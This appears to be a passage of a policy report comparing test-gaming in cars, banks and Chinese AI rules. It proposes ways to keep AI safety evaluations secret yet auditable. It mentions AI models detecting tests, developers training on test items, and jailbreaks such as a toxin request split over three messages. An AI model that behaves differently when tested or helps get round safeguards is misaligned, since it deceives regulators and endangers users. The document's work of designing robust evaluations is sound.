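Companies do part of the censoring with filters outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 sensitive queries in three versions (English and two forms of written Chinese) to five chatbots. The filters on users' questions were very consistent, but the filters on answers were much less so. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service blocked it. A downloaded model also comes without these filters. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that much of the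 censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own machines.

The record on other dangers is mixed. According to Woo, researchers outside China found that Chinese chatbots produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Woo that, in English, they could be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information. The draft standard that Bit Wise examined covered plain questions and answers and didn't require anyone to try such tricks. Chinese companies seem to have put the most effort into the content that their regulator checks most closely. A regulator that cared mainly about weapons might get similar effort on that subject.

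### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In Europe, a car maker measures a new model's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a pattern of speeds that is known in advance. For many years the rules also let companies prepare the car for the test, for example by fully charging the battery. The EU fines a manufacturer if the average official CO2 figure of its new cars is above its target, so cutting that figure by even a gram can save a lot of money.

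The official figures improved much faster than the cars did. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), an article on research by the International Council on Clean Transportation, reports that the gap between laboratory and road had grown more than fourfold since 2001. The average driver was paying around €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied. The council's later figures cover a longer period:

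| New combustion and hybrid cars | 2009 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2, grams per km | 146 | 118 | −19.5% |
| CO2 on the road, grams per km | 172 | 162 | −5.8% |

To make this comparison, ICCT (2024) converted the official figure for 2022 to the scale of the older test. The official reduction was 28 grams, but the reduction on the road was only 10 grams.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. It helped at first, but the gap then widened again, from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions*. Carmakers had presumably begun to learn how to do well on the new test, as they had on the old one, though changes in the mix of cars or how people drive may also have contributed.

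Companies can also exploit a switch to a new test. The EU planned to set its later CO2 targets as percentage cuts from results on the new test, so a high starting figure would make those targets easier to meet. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the clean transport campaign group Transport & Environment, claims that carmakers deliberately raised their results for this reason, and cites a European Commission paper in support. AI regulators could face the same problem if they base a limit on the scores of existing models, because a developer whose reference model has a high hacking score would be allowed a higher score on its next one.

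The EU can now also measure the gap directly, because since 2021 new cars have had to carry a device that records their fuel use. The European Commission compares the readings with the official values. For cars registered in 2021, CO2 emissions on the road were 23.7% higher than the official figure for petrol cars and 18.1% higher for diesel cars, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. These gaps are larger than ICCT's, which came from drivers who recorded their fuel use on a German website and may be more careful than most about saving fuel.

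The meters also exposed a much larger error for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either electricity or fuel. These cars emitted about five times their official CO2 value in 2023, according to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, mainly because the official calculation assumed that owners would drive on electricity far more often than they did. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports an even higher ratio in more recent EU data. Even perfect laboratory measurements of the engine and battery would not have corrected the assumption about drivers. AI tests contain similar assumptions, such as how many times an attacker will reword a request before giving up.

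The EU has begun to correct the assumed share of electric driving, with changes due in 2025 and 2027. Without the meters, officials would have had to argue with the industry about how often people charge their cars.

### Volkswagen and the on-road test

Volkswagen went beyond preparing for a known test by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory procedure. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn when a car is tested on rollers. It switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015, and the company later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

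Another laboratory could have repeated the official test any number of times and got the same good result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads, where the cars' software could not detect the measurements.

European officials had been working on an on-road test before the scandal, and began to phase it in during September 2017. A tester attaches instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The law sets a range of permitted conditions but doesn't fix the route, so the car's software can't detect the test by looking for one known pattern. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under these rules than from slightly older ones. At first, though, the road limit was 2.1 times the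 laboratory limit, and cars can still pollute more in conditions outside the permitted range.

For CO2, the EU changed the laboratory test and later added meters, but official values still come from the laboratory. For nitrogen oxides, a car must also pass a road test before it can be sold. The difference between the two pollutants is fairly good evidence that a check outside the laboratory works better when a company can fail it. However, carmakers could reduce nitrogen oxides by fitting equipment that already existed or using it fully, whereas large CO2 cuts often require a smaller or different car.

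### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, publishes its crash tests in detail and normally buys the cars from dealers. It can't ban a car, but a poor rating is bad publicity. In its side-impact test, a heavy barrier strikes the car at a fixed speed. Researchers at the institute compared ratings with real crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. They found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor. More careful drivers may choose better-rated cars, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

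Carmakers also concentrated on what the institute measured. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and good ratings became common. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating, and one would have been rated poor.

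The institute added passenger-side ratings in 2017. In the first round, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. These were different cars from the seven in the 2016 study, so the two results don't measure the improvement exactly. But they suggest manufacturers could protect both sides once they had a reason to.

The back seat has a similar history. The institute found that in cars made since 2007, people wearing seat belts in the back were 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than those in the front. This was mostly because the front, where the dummies sat in the older frontal tests, had become safer. In 2022 the institute added a dummy in the back seat.

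The original tests still did a lot of good. Stronger steel protects a driver equally well whether the manufacturer added it for safety or only for a better rating, and it helps in many crashes that differ from the test. Manufacturers would find this improvement hard to fake, because steel that is stronger in the laboratory is also stronger on the road.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. The US Federal Reserve runs one every year. It publishes the imagined recession in advance. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. A bank with large estimated losses has to hold more capital, which limits what it can pay its shareholders.

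For years the dispute has been about how much of the Federal Reserve's stress-test models to reveal. When the Federal Reserve expanded its disclosures in 2019, it still withheld some details. It had warned that with full access, banks could change their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risk. It had also warned that banks might copy the official models and stop developing their own, so that every bank would miss the same danger.

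Banks replied that their capital requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't examine. In December 2024, several banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on models with such large legal effects. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments on them and on future scenarios. Michael Barr, a governor who had led bank supervision, voted against the proposal and warned that it would make the tests easier to game. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve kept the existing stress-test capital requirements in place until 2027 so it could consider the comments first.

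In the early 2000s, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, published its entire stress-test model as a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The model therefore greatly underestimated mortgage losses, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Putting a model into a regulation makes it slower to change, since every revision may need a formal procedure. Publication alone didn't cause the failure, because a secret model with the same outdated numbers would have made the same mistake.

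### When a secret model makes banks too cautious

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams ask when a regulator should reveal its model to banks. They assume that banks will exploit anything they learn. But if the model is secret, a bank that is afraid of failing the test may avoid investments that would benefit society.

Suppose a bank can either make a batch of business loans or hold safe government bonds. If it makes the loans and passes the test, it earns $4 million more than it would on the bonds. If it makes the loans and fails, it loses $10 million. If the chance of failing is p, the expected gain from lending is 4(1 − p) − 10p million dollars, so the bank lends only if p is below about 29%.

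| Regulator's choice | What the bank does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model secret, with a 40% chance of failing | Buys bonds, because lending would lose it $1.6 million on average | Sound businesses don't get loans |
| Keep it secret but make the test easier, with a 20% chance of failing | Lends, for an average gain of $1.2 million | More bad loans pass |
| Reveal the model | Makes exactly the loans that the model will pass | The bank picks loans whose risk the model underestimates |

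Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can correct the excessive caution by making a secret test easier. Some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital wouldn't be very costly. The regulator could disclose only whether its model rates a type of investment above or below some cutoff.

In Lazear's speeding model, everyone would be better off if drivers never sped. A bank regulator, however, wants banks to take some risks. Similarly, an AI regulator wants models to answer legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security. A developer that faced a secret test and a large fine might make its model refuse almost anything to do with viruses, and medical researchers would lose a useful tool.

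Under China's standard, a developer can't pass by having its model refuse everything, because the refusal bank includes questions that the model must answer. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that the regulator had limited how many questions a model could decline during the tests.

An AI regulator should be more reluctant than a bank regulator to make a secret test easier. One extra bad loan has a limited cost, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic could cause enormous harm. Some excess caution is probably worthwhile for dangers of that size. For minor harms, such as rude answers, Leitner and Williams's argument for partial disclosure is more persuasive.

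### Comparing the cases

| Case | Enforcement | Breadth of the test | Independent check on results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI rules | Strong: no public release without registration | 31 risks, with most weight on political content and discrimination | The regulator's own tests and academic studies | Strong political controls, weaker evidence on other dangers |
| CO2 from cars | Strong: fines based on laboratory figures | One driving pattern | Fuel meters since 2021, with no penalty for a large gap | The laboratory figures improved about three times as much as the road figures |
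| Nitrogen oxides since 2017 | Strong: no sale without a pass | Many routes and conditions | On-road tests that a car can fail | Large reductions on the road |
| IIHS crash tests | Moderate: publicity and lost sales | A few types of crash | Records of road deaths | Fewer deaths, but slower progress in seats without a test |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Moderate: a capital requirement | One model, never updated | None before the crisis | The test missed the danger |
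| Federal Reserve stress tests | Strong: higher capital requirements | One main recession scenario a year | Losses in real recessions, which are rare | Banks hold much more capital, but the effect of full disclosure is unknown |

Strong enforcement doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The EU's fines gave carmakers a powerful reason to lower their cars' laboratory figures, whether or not the cars used less fuel on the road. The American crash institute had no legal power over manufacturers, but it still got safer cars because its test was hard to pass without making the car safer.

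Broad tests helped most when companies couldn't predict the details. The on-road test covers a range of routes, so a car needs pollution controls that work almost everywhere. China's list covers 31 risks, but a plain question on each one leaves out most of the ways a user might disguise a request.

Independent figures also let regulators find their mistakes. The IIHS could compare its ratings with road deaths, and the fuel meters showed how inaccurate the official calculation was for plug-in hybrids. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator had no such check until house prices collapsed, when it was too late to correct the model.

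### What carries over to AI

Unlike the steel in a car, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, and a developer can easily train it on particular questions. The success of crash tests is therefore weak evidence that a published set of questions would make AI safer, though it supports using tests that are hard to fake.

Crash tests are a closer comparison for accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, than for deliberate attacks. A driver doesn't choose which side of the car hits a tree, so strengthening one side prevents many deaths. Ordinary patients likewise aren't searching for the questions on which the model fails, but an attacker will look for whatever the test missed.

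Fuel meters have a partial equivalent in AI. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could let vetted outsiders check a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, and publish how often the model gave harmful help. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of risky requests in the official test but to 5% of similar requests in real use, the regulator would know the test was misleading. The regulator would have to protect users' privacy, and the check wouldn't work for models that people run on their own computers.

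Checking tests against real outcomes also wouldn't work for very rare disasters. The United States has tens of thousands of road deaths a year, enough to show whether better car safety ratings save lives. Regulators can't wait for a series of AI-assisted epidemics to find out whether a biology test works. Severe recessions are rare too, but bank regulators can at least use data from past ones. For the worst AI risks, a regulator has to rely on more realistic tests and on skilled people who try to defeat the safeguards.

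Some features could carry over to AI testing with little change. An evaluator can test the same product that customers get, as the IIHS does, instead of a copy the developer has prepared. A regulator can publish the limits and the range of conditions but not the exact test, as the EU does with the route of its on-road test. As China does, it can also test for both excessive refusals and harmful answers, and run its own questions after the company has run the known ones.

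## How tests can stay checkable without being given away

Outsiders can rerun a test even if most people can't read it. For example, a regulator could keep 500 requests for help with weapons secret and let three vetted auditors rerun them on the same model. The developer and the public would see only the method and the scores. One competent auditor is enough to catch a false score, and the developer can't train its model on requests it has never seen. Evaluators have several ways to give auditors access to a test while hiding it from developers.

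| Design | Who can rerun the test | What the developer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method with held-out items | Whoever holds the items | The method and the scores | Everyone else has to trust the holder |
| Practice set beside a hidden official set | Anyone with the practice set; only the holder for the official set | The practice items | The developer may learn the style of the test |
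| Sealed copy with a regulator | The regulator and its experts | Everything, if the developer wrote the test | The copy may be incomplete |
| Items generated from a seed | Anyone with access to the model, after the seed is public | The generating program, and later the items | The developer can train on the program's patterns |
| Published hashes | Whoever holds the items | Only the hashes, until the holder reveals items | Unaltered items can still be bad ones |
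| Secure hardware | Anyone whom both sides admit | The final score | High cost, and reliance on the hardware's maker |

### Public methods with held-out items

An evaluator can publish a test's topics, settings and scoring rule while keeping the items private. Outsiders can then criticise the method or replicate the test with new items of the same kind, but only the evaluator can rerun the original test.

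DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, is a recent example. Scale AI developed it with NIST's testing centre, CAISSI (recently renamed from CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous. That would be worrying if true, but an outsider without the questions can't check whether they were dangerous enough to refuse.

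NIST also runs the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it announced on 27 July 2026. Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes two voluntary tracks. A data provider supplies a dataset that nobody else can access and a task for models to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST tests in a closed-off environment on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST then publishes the score and its margin of error. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

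The programme began with three image tasks and results from one unnamed model. All three measures count errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether an image shows zero, one or two quantum dots, which are tiny structures that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
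| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

These figures come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which by mid-August listed only "Example Model 1". The genetics result is poor. If the measure is a plain average of the two error rates, as its name suggests, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.5.

None of the three tasks measures a dangerous skill, and NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on other tasks. So far, AITE's procedure is more relevant to regulators than its scores. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the results of all submitted systems appear online with the submitting organisation's name, so a developer can't quietly drop a bad result. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests. One gap is that a company could supply a dataset and also submit a model, which might already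 have seen the items.

### A practice set beside the official one

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include many AI companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per category. MLCommons drew both at random from the same collection. It publishes 10% of the practice set, supplies the rest on request, and keeps the official set secret.

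MLCommons offers developers two kinds of full practice test. One uses an open-source judge and runs on the developer's own machines. The other uses the same private judge as the official test, which only MLCommons can run.

Prompts were assigned to the two sets at random, so a model should get about the same score on both. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 2.75% of the practice prompts and 3.25% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, even that half-point gap is hard to explain by chance. In that case, the developer has probably trained on the practice set. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set to look for the same effect.

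A small gap between the practice and official scores is less informative, because the two sets of prompts are so similar that training on the 12,000 practice prompts may also improve the official score. Some of that improvement would be real, but the test consists of single messages from users with at most a basic knowledge of how to get round safeguards. A model could do well on both sets and still produce unsafe responses when an expert tries to get round its safeguards.

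MLCommons also keeps the exact judge models secret. A developer that had them could filter out every answer they would flag and get a perfect score, while harmful answers that the judges miss would still reach users. But secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the judges, whose errors are the largest source of uncertainty Ghosh and colleagues observed.

Testers still have to send hidden prompts to the model, and thousands of requests about bombs would set off a company's abuse detection. MLCommons (2026) therefore arranges approved channels with developers so that the test isn't blocked. But developers then know exactly which requests belong to the test, and a dishonest one could store them or answer them with a more cautious model. MLCommons relies partly on its rules to prevent this. The system a company advertises must have the same weights, prompts and safety features as the one tested,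 and a developer that breaks the rules can be permanently banned.

### Sealed copies with a regulator

A developer can deposit its test items, code, container images and logs with a regulator on the day of the test. This would be one way to use the EU Code's option of releasing evaluation material securely. The regulator and its experts can then rerun the test years later if they still have access to the model.

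A deposit stops anyone from changing the test items afterwards and keeps them away from other developers, but the developer that wrote the test can still train on them. A deposit is more useful when a third-party evaluator deposits its own held-out items, because a second organisation can then check the evaluator's scores.

The most likely failure is that nobody opens the copy until there is a dispute, and a file turns out to be missing. A regulator could avoid this by running 20 of the items on a small open model as soon as the copy arrives. The copy would also need the same strong security as an archive of logs, but the strictest security would limit who could rerun the tests. NIST (2026) announced in May that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, where only people with clearance could rerun anything.

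### Items that don't exist until the model is fixed

A seed is a number that determines all the "random" choices a program makes, so anyone who runs the same program with the same seed gets the same items. For example, an evaluator might write a program that builds hacking exercises from 20 security flaws and 10 network layouts, with new passwords and flags each time. The test would go like this:

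1. The evaluator publishes the program, or just its hash.
2. The developer publishes a hash of its model, so it can't change the model unnoticed.
3. A public source of random numbers supplies the seed.
4. The evaluator generates 100 exercises and runs the test.
5. The evaluator publishes the seed and the program. Anyone with access to the model can now build the same exercises and rerun the test.

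The developer has to commit to a model before it sees the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic certificates for AI models, illustrates a workflow in which the developer sees the data first. A developer could then tune the model to the data before committing to it.

The seed should come from a public source, because an evaluator who chose it could try 1,000 seeds and keep the one that produced the easiest exercises. One suitable source is drand, a network of independent organisations that jointly publish a new random value every three seconds.

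This design allows the widest reruns, but the program may produce millions of exercises that are all built on the same 20 flaws. A developer that has the program can generate practice exercises and train the model to refuse anything that looks like them. Generated items also suit some subjects better than others, because a program can easily vary a network but would struggle to invent realistic situations in which a model might deceive its supervisor.

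### What hashes can prove

An evaluator can publish the hash of each held-out item before a test. If a developer later challenges its score, a court's expert can confirm that nobody has swapped or edited an item. The evaluator should add a long random string, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. Otherwise a developer could hash its own guesses and see whether any matched.

A benchmark's hash doesn't show that its questions are any good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), a paper on proofs that a model obtained its reported score, suggests that a company could show progress between two models on a secret benchmark by sharing only the benchmark's hash. It acknowledges that such results are "information-free in a vacuum". A company that reports 95% on a secret test might have used 500 easy questions.

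Outsiders therefore need to read at least some of the items, and the holder shouldn't choose which ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes using drand to make the selection. The holder registers the salted hashes with several independent servers. A random value that drand publishes a few seconds later determines which items the holder must reveal, and any item it fails to produce counts against it. The draw is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not enough of drand's operators collude to control it.

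A 10% sample has about a 1 − 0.9ᵏ chance of revealing at least one of k bad items, which is more than 99% for 50 bad items but only 10% for one. A dishonest holder could also register the same items several times in different orders and show only the sample with the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, with ten bad items among 1,000, making five hidden attempts instead of one raises the holder's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, they propose agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having the servers accept only one registration under that name.

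The method can't detect anything the holder left out before calculating the hashes. An evaluator could remove every question its preferred model failed and still pass this check.

### Private tests on private models

If the evaluator doesn't want to share its test items and the developer doesn't want to share its model, they can put both on secure hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside.

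Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave like this:

1. The enclave starts, and its hardware issues a signed statement that identifies the software inside.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the items. The record goes into a public log.
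5. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a small Llama model.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
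| Graphics processor, the usual chip for AI | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a graphics processor. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, but that matches the ratio between the two setups without an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

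At the prototype's speed, 500 requests of 500 tokens each would take about 38 hours and cost $14.50, which is acceptable. The hacking tests in the third international exercise could use almost 3 billion tokens per model. Running them on one model would take a single enclave more than 50 years and cost about $174,000.

The prototype also had to use a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor. The enclave can certify that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

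Confidential tests of larger models are now feasible. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that ran such tests on a private Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave with graphics processors. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons among the partners, and reports that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. However, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so a sceptic might want the test repeated on another company's machines. The US government is also interested, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that took part in Google's pilot.

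Both sides still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result less likely but increase the risk of a leak, because a single broken enclave could expose the model and the test items.

An enclave that releases only a total score also hides the logs from auditors. If the command tool crashed in 30 of 100 hacking exercises, the enclave would still certify the wrong score. It should also produce an encrypted log that a vetted auditor can open.

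### How quickly a pool of items wears out

An evaluator can keep most of its test items secret and still let others check past rounds. For example, it could draw 500 items at random from a pool of 5,000 each round, run the test and then publish those 500. Anyone with access to the model could then rerun that round.

If published items stay in the pool, each item has a 90% chance of not being drawn in any one round, so the expected share that is public after t rounds is 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

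| Rounds completed | Share of the pool that is public | Known items in the next draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50 |
| 3 | 27% | 136 |
| 5 | 41% | 205 |
| 10 | 65% | 326 |

After five rounds, a model that has learned to refuse all the published requests but gives harmful answers to 10% of new ones would score about 5.9% (10% of 295 items, divided by 500) and look much safer than it is.

To prevent this, the evaluator has to replace published items with new secret ones. Suppose K items in the pool are public before a draw. The draw takes a tenth of the pool, so it contains about K/10 known items and makes the other 500 − K/10 public. If the evaluator then replaces r public items, the number of public items stops growing when r = 500 − K/10. This gives a simple rule:

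**new items per round = 500 − known items allowed in each draw**

An evaluator that accepts 25 known items per draw must write 475 new ones each round. If it writes only 250, the number of known items per draw will gradually rise to 250. A larger pool slows this rise but doesn't change the final number. If the evaluator stopped reusing published items and wrote no new ones, the pool would be empty after ten rounds.

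Allowing 100 known items instead of 25 could make it easier to detect whether a developer trained on them. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 100 known items but harmful answers to 40 of the 400 new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance and is good evidence of such training. Only the 400 new items should count towards the official score.

New items must also resemble the ones they replace, or scores will change because the test has become easier or harder. MLCommons plans to recalculate the balance of topics, difficulty and language in AILuminate whenever it adds or removes prompts, and to commission new prompts where it finds gaps. It will retire prompts when they stop distinguishing between models, for example because every model passes, rather than on fixed dates. It also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, so outsiders can examine the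 process without reading the prompts.

Few benchmarks do any of this. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, which gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 and gave AILuminate 75.

### What secrecy costs

A developer can't contest an exercise it hasn't seen. If the limit on a hacking test is 20 exercises and a model solves 22, the developer only has to show that the scorer wrongly passed two, but it doesn't know what any of the exercises were. An appeal procedure could solve most of this problem. Independent experts would read the disputed exercises first, and if they couldn't settle the matter, the regulator would show the developer all 22. The regulator would then have to replace them.

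Mistakes in a test also last longer when few people can look for them. Outside users could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. The holder of a hidden test has to pay reviewers to look for faults, and might prefer not to hear about errors in scores it has already published. A regulator could require the holder to have outsiders regularly review a random sample of the test's problems and to publish the error rate.

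Hiding a test mainly changes who has to be trusted. The main worry with a public test is that the developer will misuse the items, whereas the holder of a hidden test could leak them to a favoured company, pick harder ones for a company it dislikes, or be careless with them. One safeguard is to divide the items at random between two holders. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of one holder's 250 items and 10% of the other's, somebody should investigate whether the first holder's items have leaked.

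A government can keep test items secret and still publish what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and what follows from a failure. Outsiders need this information to judge whether the test is sensible, and it wouldn't help a developer train on the answers. But governments may withhold it too. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that almost nobody knew what was in the US government's voluntary framework for evaluating leading models. The government had just released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents about the framework.

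### A fixed core with changing tests around it

A regulator could combine several test designs, for example 100 public exercises that stay the same for years, 500 hidden ones that change each round, and two weeks of open-ended testing by experts.

The fixed core lets the regulator compare models from different years, and anyone can rerun it. The hidden items, which change, show whether a good score extends to questions the developer hasn't seen. If a new model gives harmful answers to 3% of the core items and 9% of the hidden ones, while older models did about equally well on both sets, the developer has probably trained on the core, and the regulator should rely on the 9% figure.

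Even new items can be too easy if they don't adapt to the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the model's responses. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Methods that worked on one AI system were often less effective on another, so a fixed list of attacks would not have tested them all equally well. PRISM Eval was reporting on its own tool, but the size of the increase is a good reason to include adaptive tests.

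Nobody can repeat two weeks of expert testing exactly, but the experts can leave a record from which an auditor can reconstruct it. The record should contain:

- the model version, settings and safeguards
- what the testers were looking for, and how many hours they spent
- every conversation, including the attempts that failed
- each change of approach, with the reason for it and its effect, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for changes to automated tests
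- the exact steps of any attack that worked.

With those steps, an auditor can rerun an attack without repeating the search that found it. Suppose an expert discovers on her fourth day of testing that a model will explain how to make a toxin if she spreads the request over three messages. The auditor can send the same three messages 20 times and find that the model gives a harmful answer 14 times. The evaluator can then write ten variations on the attack and add them to the hidden pool, to check whether the developer fixes the underlying weakness or only blocks those three messages.

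A search that finds nothing is harder to check. If the record shows that two experts spent 160 hours and tried 30 kinds of attack, a regulator can put some trust in the result and ask other experts what is missing from the list. If it shows only that "testers found no serious problems", the regulator can't tell how long they looked or what they tried.
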